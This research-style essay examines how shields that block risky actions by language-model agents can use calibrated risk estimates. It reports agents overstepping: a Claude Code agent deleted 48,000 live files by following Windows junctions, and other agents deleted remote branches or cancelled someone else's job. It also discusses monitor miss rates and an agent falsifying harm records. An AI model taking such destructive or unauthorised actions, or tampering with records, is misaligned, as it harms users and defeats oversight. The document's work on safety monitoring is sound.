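# Calibrated risk estimates for probabilistic shielding of language-model agents

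## Shields, risk estimates and what calibration means

A shield is a component that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it, or replaces it with a safer one. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. A probabilistic shield allows actions that carry some chance of harm, but blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit.

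Developers now put checks of this general kind around language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools (a shell, a browser, an email account) over many steps. Harm here means an event that a stated safety constraint forbids, such as the loss of files the user wanted to keep. A shield for a warehouse robot can compute the probability of harm from a model of the warehouse. That probability is harder to estimate for an agent working on somebody's laptop, because nobody has such a model and the estimate has to come from another source.

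### A deletion and two kinds of shield

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on the developer's account. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, one of the agent's jobs was to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files kept elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and deleted what it found there.

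Just before the command ran, the agent had proposed deleting a folder and everything inside it. A shield at that point would have had the text of the command and perhaps the conversation that led to it. The same command is routine on most machines, but it was disastrous on this one because of where some links pointed, and the text of the command doesn't show where they pointed.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built classical shields, which forbid any action after which the environment could force a violation, however unlikely that is. Such a shield has to plan ahead, just as a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. If the shield's model of the environment is right, the violation never happens. But almost every action carries some risk, so a classical shield may block most actions, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026)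 point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. For a coding agent, that would rule out nearly every deletion, overwrite and upload.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the more liberal version, in which violations may occur but only with small probability. One of their examples is an autonomous taxi whose specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%. A limit of this sort is a risk budget, the largest probability or rate of harm the user accepts. (What a shield really guarantees when it applies such a limit one action at a time is a harder matter.)

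The two kinds of rule can be used together. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who forbid recursive deletes outright and let an automatic classifier judge the rest. An outright ban makes sense for a command that is very destructive and seldom necessary. It would not work for everything an agent does, so the remaining actions still need a judgement of how risky they are.

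### Where a robot's shield gets its number

Shields for robots and games start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid, with wind blowing from the southwest. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building. If *p* is 0.9, the immediate risk of flying north is 10%. An absolute shield would never let the drone enter 4A, because the wind could cause a crash whichever way it turned, whereas a probabilistic shield can take into account how likely a crash is.

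A move that is safe in itself may lead to a cell where every further move is risky, so the calculation works backwards from the crashes. Cells with a building get a risk of 1, and all others start at 0. The risk of an action is the average risk of the cells it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and each cell without a building gets the risk of its safest action. Repeating this until the values stop changing gives, for every action in every cell, the chance of an eventual crash if the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards. A program called a model checker computes these risks, and the shield only looks them up.

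The answer is exact only for the model. Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, and had to learn how the other moving parties behave by counting their moves in small practice arenas. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot protect against something that matters for safety if the model leaves it out. Still, a person can write down a model of a grid, a wind and a few opponents, and current methods can handle billions of states.

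Shields are hard to apply to language-model agents. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such agents usually lack both things a shield needs, a model of the environment and a safety rule precise enough to check against that model. Any model the agent has of its environment is implicit in its parameters and context, and its actions are text or tool calls rather than choices from a short fixed list.

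Missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than size. Harm often depends on facts that are not in the computer at all, such as what the user meant, and no table of transition probabilities contains them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it moved to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

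Other facts are on the machine, where a shield can check them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check for whether a repository has unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and for whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Such checks reduce uncertainty, but they don't provide the known probabilities that a shield would have in a grid with known winds.

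A risk estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or system gives as the probability that an action, or the run that follows it, leads to harm. The estimate can be wrong even though it has the form of a probability.

Anthropic's auto mode is a shield in the sense used here, but it outputs a verdict rather than a probability. A separate language model gives a quick yes or no on each action that simpler rules have not already cleared, and reasons at length only about those it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the full procedure blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. A later experiment showed a dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught it 89% of the time.

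So a yes-or-no check can be well worth having, but a user cannot set it to accept a risk of one harm in a thousand actions but not one in a hundred. Its miss rate doesn't give the risk either, because the share of allowed actions that are harmful also depends on how often the agent proposes harmful ones.

### Three predictors and 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would cause harm. Three predictors assign each action a risk estimate, and a shield blocks every action whose estimate is above 15%.

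Predictor A gives every action a risk of 2%. Predictor B gives 20% to 100 of the actions, including all 20 harmful ones, and 0% to the other 900. Predictor C picks out the same 100 actions but gives them 10%.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Harms blocked at 15% | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2% for all | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.50 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| B: 20% for 100, 0% for 900 | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.96 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 980 |
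| C: 10% for 100, 0% for 900 | 0.01 | 0.0170 | 0.96 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the actions it gives a 5% chance of harm turn out harmful. Predictor A gives 2% to 1,000 actions, and 2% of them are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because it gives every action the same estimate. A shield that relies on it must allow every action or, if its limit is below 2%, block every action. Predictor B is calibrated too, since 20 of the 100 actions it marks at 20% are harmful and none of the rest are. Predictor C is miscalibrated because it states 10% where the frequency is 20%.

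The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the size of such gaps. To compute it, one groups predictions with similar estimates, takes the difference between the average estimate and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. For C, the gap is 10 percentage points on a tenth of the actions and zero elsewhere, so its ECE is 0.01. On real data, the ECE also depends on how one groups the predictions, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

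Discrimination is how well a score separates harmful from harmless cases, whatever its numerical scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Under B, each harmful action outscores 900 of the 980 harmless ones and ties with the other 80, so the AUROC is 940/980, or about 0.96. C has the same AUROC because it ranks the actions in the same order. A gives every action the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

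The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For B, each of the 20 harmful actions contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and each of the 80 harmless actions in the marked group contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 16, or 0.016 per action.

*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes a standard decomposition of the Brier score that goes back to Murphy in 1973. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for sorting cases into groups with different harm rates, plus a constant that depends only on how common harm is. Here the constant is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Predictor A has no penalty and no reward, so its score equals the constant. B and C both have a reward of 0.0036, and C also has a penalty of 0.001.

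With B, the shield stops all 20 harms but raises 80 false alarms. With C it stops none, as with A, although C's Brier score is much closer to B's and its AUROC is the same as B's. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns of a related problem, that choosing by Brier score may favour a miscalibrated model that ranks well over a better calibrated one that ranks less well.

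These problems are worse when harm is rare. C's calibration error of one percentage point looks negligible only because the average includes 900 easy actions along with the 100 that matter. A predictor that gave 0% to everything would have a Brier score of 0.02, which also looks excellent compared with the 0.25 that a constant forecast gets when half of all cases are harmful. Low values on either measure are easy to get when harm is rare, and they mean little unless compared with the score of a constant guess.

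A's defect is more serious than C's because A has no ranking, so rescaling its numbers can't fix it. By contrast, doubling C's numbers turns it into B. More generally, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains, a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC, so one can correct the scale without changing the ranking. Finding the right correction requires labelled outcomes, which are scarce for rare harms.

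Keeping C's estimates and lowering the limit to 5% would also make the shield block the same 100 actions as with B, but 5% would no longer mean a 5% chance of harm. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes the same point about robots, that without calibration a threshold is only a tuned constant. It also surveyed earlier robot systems and found none that screened actions with a learned predictor, backed it with a fixed safety filter and reported whether the risk estimates were calibrated.

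A risk budget must also specify whether it covers a single action or an episode, meaning one complete run of the agent on one task. The 15% limit applies per action, but users probably care more about the risk per episode, and calibration per action does not guarantee calibration per episode. Lin and colleagues show why with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each step has a 50% chance of success, and so does the whole run. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the run never succeeds. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases. Similarly, if each of 50 actions has a 1% risk of harm, the risk per episode can be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how the risks are correlated.

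A shield for a language-model agent therefore needs risk estimates that separate harmful actions from harmless ones and match how often harm occurs. Can language models' predictions about actions supply them, and if not, what can? One approach is to train a predictor on past cases until its output can be used directly as a probability of harm, as *ProbGuard* (2026) attempts for unsafe text. A second is to take any risk score, even a badly scaled one, and correct it by conformal calibration, which uses held-out labelled cases to choose a limit that keeps the expected loss within the budget. A third is to learn a model of the agent's behaviour and surroundings from recorded runs, combine it with explicit rules about what counts as harm, and compute the probability much as a robot's shield does.

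## What a probabilistic shield guarantees when its probabilities are wrong

A shield can let a run go badly even when all its probabilities are exact, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Better risk estimates can reduce errors in the probabilities but do not solve this problem, so we first need to examine what the shield guarantees when the model is right.

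### Rules that take the model as given

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses no probabilities. Its designers supply a coarse description of everything the environment might do, and an algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The algorithm finds the winning region *W*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whatever the opponent does. The rule is then:

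allow action *a* in state *s* if every state that could follow lies in *W*

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They proved that such a shield prevents every violation, and that it blocks an action only if a violation could otherwise follow in some environment that fits the designers' description. The designers don't need to know how likely any particular inflow is, but the proof applies only if the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second.

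The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues, usually called a δ-shield, needs the full Markov decision process, or at least the part that matters for safety. Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of harm from state *s*, and let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of harm if the agent takes action *a* and then behaves as safely as possible. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows *a* when

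δ · *R*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*(*s*)

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. This relative rule always allows at least one action, whereas a fixed ceiling on risk could block every action in a dangerous state. But when some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, however small, because twice zero is still zero. Heck and colleagues saw this in their benchmarks, where the δ-shield permitted no risky action for any positive δ.

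Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, partly because a learned model's errors accumulate over longer horizons. In Pac-Man mazes with three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being encircled. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues compute the same kind of risk while the agent is running, and only for situations it is about to reach. They acknowledge that here too the agent can end up in a state where every action is likely to lead to a violation.

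The definition of *R* has a deeper problem that a longer horizon would not fix. It assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after the current action, but the agent may not be. Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the constraint with high probability.

In a small example from Heck and colleagues, a shield lets an agent exceed the user's risk limit. Suppose the limit is 20%, and the agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of harm or a slower route with none. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. At the first stage, the safest course has a total risk of 10%. Taking the shortcut and then the slower route raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut, because half of 19% is less than 10%. At the second stage the figures are again 10% and 19%,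 so the shield allows that shortcut too. An agent that takes both comes to harm with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27.1%.

Every number in this calculation is exact. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent skipped the first, and a δ-shield does not record whether it did.

The gap can be much larger. Heck and colleagues simulated a device that tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. They tested a variant of the δ-shield that uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. With or without this shield, a greedy agent had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state, when the limit was 1%.

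### A budget that travels with the agent

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing memory. They attach to each state a number *q*, the probability of harm that the agent may still use up, which starts at the user's limit. When the agent acts, it must also name the budget *q*′(*s*′) that it will have in each state *s*′ that could come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

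Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *q*′(*s*′) ≤ *q*  and  *q*′(*s*′) ≥ *V*(*s*′)

Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. *V* = 1 in any state where harm has occurred. If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its possible actions.

In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 20%. The first shortcut has a 10% chance of immediate harm, so the budget at the second stage can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11.1%. The second shortcut needs 19%, so the shield blocks it. An agent that took the slower route first would still have its 20% and could take the second shortcut.

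The first condition means the expected budget never rises from one step to the next, and the budget equals 1 once harm has happened. The probability of harm therefore cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this bound holds for the whole run, both during and after training.

The second condition prevents the agent from entering a state with a risk budget smaller than *V*, the minimum risk it will face there. The usual way of computing *V* approaches it from below, and an underestimate could let the agent enter a state with too little budget, so the paper uses algorithms that give an upper bound.

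All of this depends on knowing *P*, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. In their largest test, a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, the model was available and the agent stayed within a 1% limit throughout. But suppose the first shortcut in the example really has a 15% chance of harm, and the model gives 10%. An agent that takes it and then behaves as safely as it can has a 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 23.5% chance of harm. The shield's calculations are still consistent with each other, because they all use the incorrect 10% figure.

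### Learned substitutes for the model

Two approaches drop the known model and state how much the guarantee loses. In ProSh, which Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, introduced, a learned critic takes the model's place. A critic is a network that predicts the future cost of an action, with a cost *t* steps ahead counting for γ^*t* of its full value. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of the lowest achievable cost after action *a*. The agent proposes a probability π(*a*) and a budget *y*(*a*) for each action, and the shield requires

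*y*(*a*) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*)  and  γ · Σ π(*a*) · *y*(*a*) ≤ *x*

where *x* is the budget it has left. If the sum is too large, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average down. Provided the starting budget *x*₀ covers the critic's own estimate of the unavoidable cost, ProSh guarantees that

expected discounted cost ≤ *x*₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

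where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.98, which gives most weight to roughly the next 50 steps, the extra term is 100Δ. If one harm costs 1 and a developer can tolerate an extra expected cost of 0.01, the critic must be accurate to within 0.0001 everywhere, even in states the agent hardly ever visits.

The paper lists conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero. One is learning with an exact table of values and sufficient exploration, which means trying every action in every state repeatedly. This is practical in a simulator, but on a laptop with real files it would include the deletions that the shield is meant to prevent.

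In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept the cost below the limit from the start in two and after a few steps in two more. In one task, where a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost was within the limit by less than one standard deviation. These are good results, but they do not establish the value of Δ, which is needed to calculate the bound.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, learn a world model instead, meaning a model that predicts which state follows from an action. Their shield simulates many possible futures of *n* steps and counts the share that contain a violation. If *r* is that share, λ is the tolerated risk and ε is a margin for error, the rule is:

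let the agent act if *r* ≤ λ − ε; otherwise hand control to a backup policy trained to avoid harm

The simulated futures follow the agent's own policy, so the estimate doesn't depend on the agent suddenly becoming careful. This improves on *R*, but the world model must be very accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that *r* is within ε of the true risk, with high probability, if the shield simulates enough futures and the model's error in predicting the next state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε²/(2*n*²) in every state. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

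Their bound, after a standard conversion, allows the model's one-step probability for any event to be wrong by at most ε/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of steps and ε is the margin. For 50 steps and a margin of 1%, that is 0.01 of a percentage point. The shield would also need about 74,000 simulated futures per decision to be 95% confident of its estimate. When the shield intervenes, safety depends on how well the backup policy has learned its task.

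In one navigation task, an agent trained with a version of this method committed about 9,400 violations in a million frames, compared with about 25,000 for an agent trained with a comparison algorithm. The reduction is large, but the remaining violations show how far a shield falls short of its theoretical guarantee while its world model and backup policy are still being learned. For a language-model agent, the world model would have to come from recorded runs.

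### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Given a perfect model, the classical shield keeps every agent within a limit of zero and never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Heck and colleagues used a five-state counterexample to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in general, even with a perfect model.

Suppose the risk limit is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to state 1 or state 2. In each state, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. An agent that chooses the harmful action only in state 1, or only in state 2, has a 50% risk of causing harm, which is within the limit. An agent that chooses it in both states is certain to cause harm.

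Suppose the coin sends the agent to state 1, where it proposes the harmful action. Blocking the action would interfere with an agent that is within the limit, so a fully permissive shield must allow it. By the same argument, the shield must allow the harmful action in state 2. But then it also allows the agent that causes harm every time. The shield cannot distinguish these agents, because they differ only in what they would have done had the coin landed the other way.

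The difficulty doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because harm on either branch breaks that limit. A shield with any other limit has to assume something about the branches that didn't happen, and Heck and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent was as safe as possible on all other branches. At each step it adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far:

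incurred risk = Σ (probability of getting to this point) × (*R*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))

It allows an action as long as this total stays within the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the three-stage example, this works. The first shortcut adds 0.09, which is within the allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The second would bring the total to 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.171, so the shield blocks it. But in the coin example, the harmful action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either state, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it in both and harm becomes certain. An optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that is within the limit, but it can't guarantee that an agent stays within it.

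A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous agent possible, and permits risky actions only when that margin is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the coin example, it blocks the harmful action in both states. This shield is always safe, but on the benchmarks it permitted only the actions that a classical shield did, so using a probabilistic limit gave the agent no extra freedom there.

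A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the coin example, one such shield permits the harmful action only in state 1, and another permits it only in state 2. A third permits it with probability up to 0.3 in state 1 and up to 0.7 in state 2. All three reach the 50% risk limit, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so someone has to decide which risks to accept.

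Heck and colleagues make that decision from logs. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the actions the agent has tried. They add an action to the shield, together with the history that led to it, if the worst combination of permitted actions still stays within the limit. The order matters because adding one action may leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one considered later.

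In a drone-delivery task with a cautious agent and a 1% limit, the classical shield allowed 55% of the agent's actions. A shield built from logs allowed 83%, and the probability of a crash was 1%. Another version learns during operation, but it must wait until the next episode to permit new actions. If it permitted them immediately, it would allow the harmful action in whichever state the coin picked, and harm would again be certain.

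The budget-carrying shield avoids the theorem in a different way. Its agent must divide the budget between states 1 and 2 before the coin lands, for instance by giving 100% to one, so the shield has a record of what the agent reserved for the branch that didn't happen. A coding agent proposes a shell command without dividing a budget among the possible next states. A developer could ask it to do so, but checking the division would require the probabilities of those states, which nobody has.

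### What calibration buys

Calibration gives a more modest guarantee, and it requires no model of the environment. Let *p* be the risk estimate for an action, and let the shield allow the action when *p* ≤ λ. Under perfect calibration, each group of actions with the same estimate has a harm rate equal to that estimate, so no allowed group has a rate above λ. The harm rate of all allowed actions is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so it cannot be above λ either:

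P(harm | *p* ≤ λ) = average of *p* over the allowed actions ≤ λ

For instance, if a shield with a risk limit of 5% allows 600 actions with an estimated risk of 1% and 400 with an estimated risk of 4%, about 6 + 16 = 22 of them will be harmful, or 2.2%. This guarantee is useful to a company that runs a million agent actions a day and wants to know how many will go wrong. It holds even if the predictor is a black box.

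Even small calibration errors can substantially weaken the shield's guarantee when the limit on the harm rate, λ, is low. The average error among the allowed actions can be as large as the expected calibration error divided by the share of actions that the shield allows. If the calibration error is one percentage point, which would look excellent in most published tables, and the shield allows 90% of actions, the harm rate among the allowed actions may be as high as λ plus 1.1 percentage points. That is tolerable if λ is 5%, but if λ is 0.1%, the true rate could be twelve times the limit.

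Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a particular state. Suppose 1,000 commands each delete a folder and its contents. In 10 cases the folder contains links to live files, as in the Claude Code incident, and the command destroys those files. The other 990 commands do no harm. A predictor that has only the text of the command gives each one a 1% probability of harm, and it is perfectly calibrated. A shield with a 2% limit allows all 1,000 commands, including the 10 that are certain to destroy live files.

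Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee the accuracy that ProSh requires. The calibration error in this example is zero, but in the ten bad cases the estimate is 1% and the true risk is 100%, so Δ is 0.99. Calibrated estimates are right on average, but the theorem requires a bound on the worst-case error. A predictor that first checked the folder for links could estimate 0% for the 990 safe cases and 100% for the ten bad ones.

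### Fifty steps at 1%

A limit per action also has to be converted into a limit per run. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the agent has a 1% chance of causing harm, given that it has caused none so far. The chance of completing all 50 steps without harm is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the risk per run is about 39.5%. This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each 1% is already conditional on the agent having caused no earlier harm.

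| Steps in the run | Risk per run at 1% per step | Risk per step that keeps the run at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.020% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.0050% |

An agent that mostly reads files will do much better than the figures in the middle column, since few of its actions come near the limit. But the limit doesn't guarantee this, because a shield set to 1% per action lets an agent take a 1% risk on every action. To keep the total risk of a 50-step run to 1%, a fixed limit would have to be about 0.02% per step, or one harm in 5,000 actions.

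A less rigid shield keeps a running total of the estimates for the actions it has allowed, and stops allowing risky ones when the next would take the total above 1%. It could allow a single action at 1%, or ten actions at 0.1% each. The risk per run stays within 1% if the agent can always stop harmlessly and if each estimate is correct on average given all the estimates before it. The second condition is stronger than ordinary calibration, and it fails if, for example, one misunderstanding of the user's request makes every later action more dangerous than its estimate.

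A persistent error accumulates in the running total. Suppose the predictor gives each of 50 steps a risk of 0.02%, but the true risk is 0.12%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The estimates add up to a risk of 1% per run, but the true risk is 1 − 0.9988⁵⁰, or about 5.8%. When the risks are small, underestimating each step's risk by *e* makes the total for *n* steps too low by roughly *n* × *e*, which here is 50 × 0.1 = 5 percentage points.

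The bounds for learned models have the same form. In ProSh, the factor 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps, and Goodall and Belardinelli must divide their permitted error by *n*. A guarantee for a run ten times as long therefore requires estimates ten times as accurate at each step.

A developer also cannot count on overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. The shield blocks many of the actions whose risk the predictor overestimates and allows many of those whose risk it underestimates, so the estimates for the allowed actions tend to be too low. A developer would need thousands of labelled cases to detect an error of a tenth of a percentage point in those estimates.

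## The case for a trained predictor of harm

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose training a model to predict harm and blocking any action whose predicted risk is above a limit. The model would learn from data how a laptop, its files and its user behave, so nobody would have to write this down. When several explanations fit the data, the model's estimate would take all of them into account.

A trained predictor has an advantage over a shield with a fixed model because it could account for uncertainty about what the user meant. Given the request "clean up old branches", for example, it could rate deleting remote branches as riskier the more likely it is that the user meant only the local copies.

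### Theories and the cautious theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a set of theories. A theory is a probabilistic account of how the observations come about, and it also gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. Each theory has a prior, which is its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, its probability given the data:

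posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data under the theory

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the posteriors of all theories add up to 1.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. Averaging their harm estimates works well if the member who is right agrees with the majority. If that member is in the minority, the average may be far too low. A shield could instead use the highest estimate on the committee, but then one far-fetched theory could block everything. Bengio and his co-authors therefore choose, for each action, the theory that maximises

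posterior × probability of harm

They call this the cautious theory. The shield takes that theory's probability of harm, without the posterior, as its risk estimate.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), and the set must include the true theory with a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on no other theory has a higher posterior. After that point, a theory can have a larger product than the true theory only if it gives a higher probability of harm. A developer cannot determine from the theorem when that point has been reached.

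If the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, and the bound no longer covers the true risk. For example, if every theory treats a Windows junction as an ordinary folder, even the cautious theory does not account for the danger of deleting one.

### What caution costs

Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up script, and three theories about the script remain after the data are in.

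| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm per run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script removes only temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It sometimes removes files the user wants | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| It follows links into live files | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 0.0134, or about 1.3%. The third theory has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory, which makes the risk estimate 80%. With a 5% limit, a shield that uses the average allows the script, but one that uses the cautious theory blocks it.

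The average is the calibrated estimate. If the posteriors are sound, about 1.3% of actions will cause harm across many unrelated decisions with this same spread of theories. But 1,000 runs of this particular script would cause about 1, 50 or 800 harms, depending on which theory is true, so its harm rate is not 1.3% under any of them. A user who could not tolerate a 1% chance of 800 harms has good reason to prefer the cautious estimate.

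If the posteriors are sound, the cautious estimate is 800 times too high in 90% of such cases and 16 times too high in another 9%. Because it is a deliberate overestimate, a 5% limit applied to it no longer corresponds to a 5% harm rate, and the shield will block a great deal of that user's harmless work.

The estimate can also change abruptly. After a single harmless run, the posterior of the third theory falls to about 0.2%, the second becomes the cautious theory, and the estimate drops from 80% to 5%. After 33 harmless runs, the estimate drops to 0.1%. But a shield that blocks the script prevents the agent from collecting this evidence. It would have to come from elsewhere, such as trial runs on a copy of the project. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour by a mentor might reduce it.

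The cautious estimate can also be too low. If the third theory had a posterior of 0.1% and the second 9.9%, the second would be the cautious theory and the estimate would be 5%. If the third theory were true, the actual risk would be 80%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only once the data have given the true theory the highest posterior.

### When observations depend on each other

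An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because each action affects what the agent observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − *f*, where *f* is the chance of failure the user accepts. The bounds hold because, with this probability, the posterior of the true theory never falls below *f* times its prior. They explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by that posterior. Nobody can expect to profit from holding the stock, so the chance that its price ever rises by a factor of 1/*f* is at most *f*.

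The first bound follows by division:

true probability of harm ≤ largest product / (*f* × prior of the true theory)

If the three theories about the script had equal priors, the bound for *f* = 5% would be 0.008/(0.05 × 1/3), or 48%. For *f* = 1% it would be 240%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The second bound is usually more useful. It is the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain after implausible ones are discarded. The theories are ranked by posterior, and each is kept if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than *f* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *f* the true theory is always kept, so the highest estimate among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true risk.

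In the script example, *f* = 5% allows any α below 0.0167. With α = 0.015, the third theory drops out and the bound is 5%. But *f* = 1% requires an α below 0.0033, which keeps the third theory in the set and makes the bound 80%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore moves the action from the edge of a 5% limit to far above it.

A developer also doesn't know the prior probability of the true theory, which shrinks as the number of candidate theories grows. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00000005, so the shield must consider almost every theory that the data have not virtually ruled out. According to the paper, finding these theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

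Keeping unlikely theories has one benefit that averaging lacks. Consider a theory in which *H* means that harm has occurred, and another in which *H* means that the system has recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the two as long as the records are correct, but if an agent falsifies a record, the data from then on favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until a record is first wrong. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the shield can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

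### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls. At the start, every arm gets a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can read, and the program draws a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a one, and individual payouts vary around that average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout expected from the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms that pay the most on average are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

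Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with the same prior. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, and a shield forbids any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the experiment compared shields based on the average risk, on the cautious theory and on the set defined by α. It also included a "cheating" shield that used the true probabilities.

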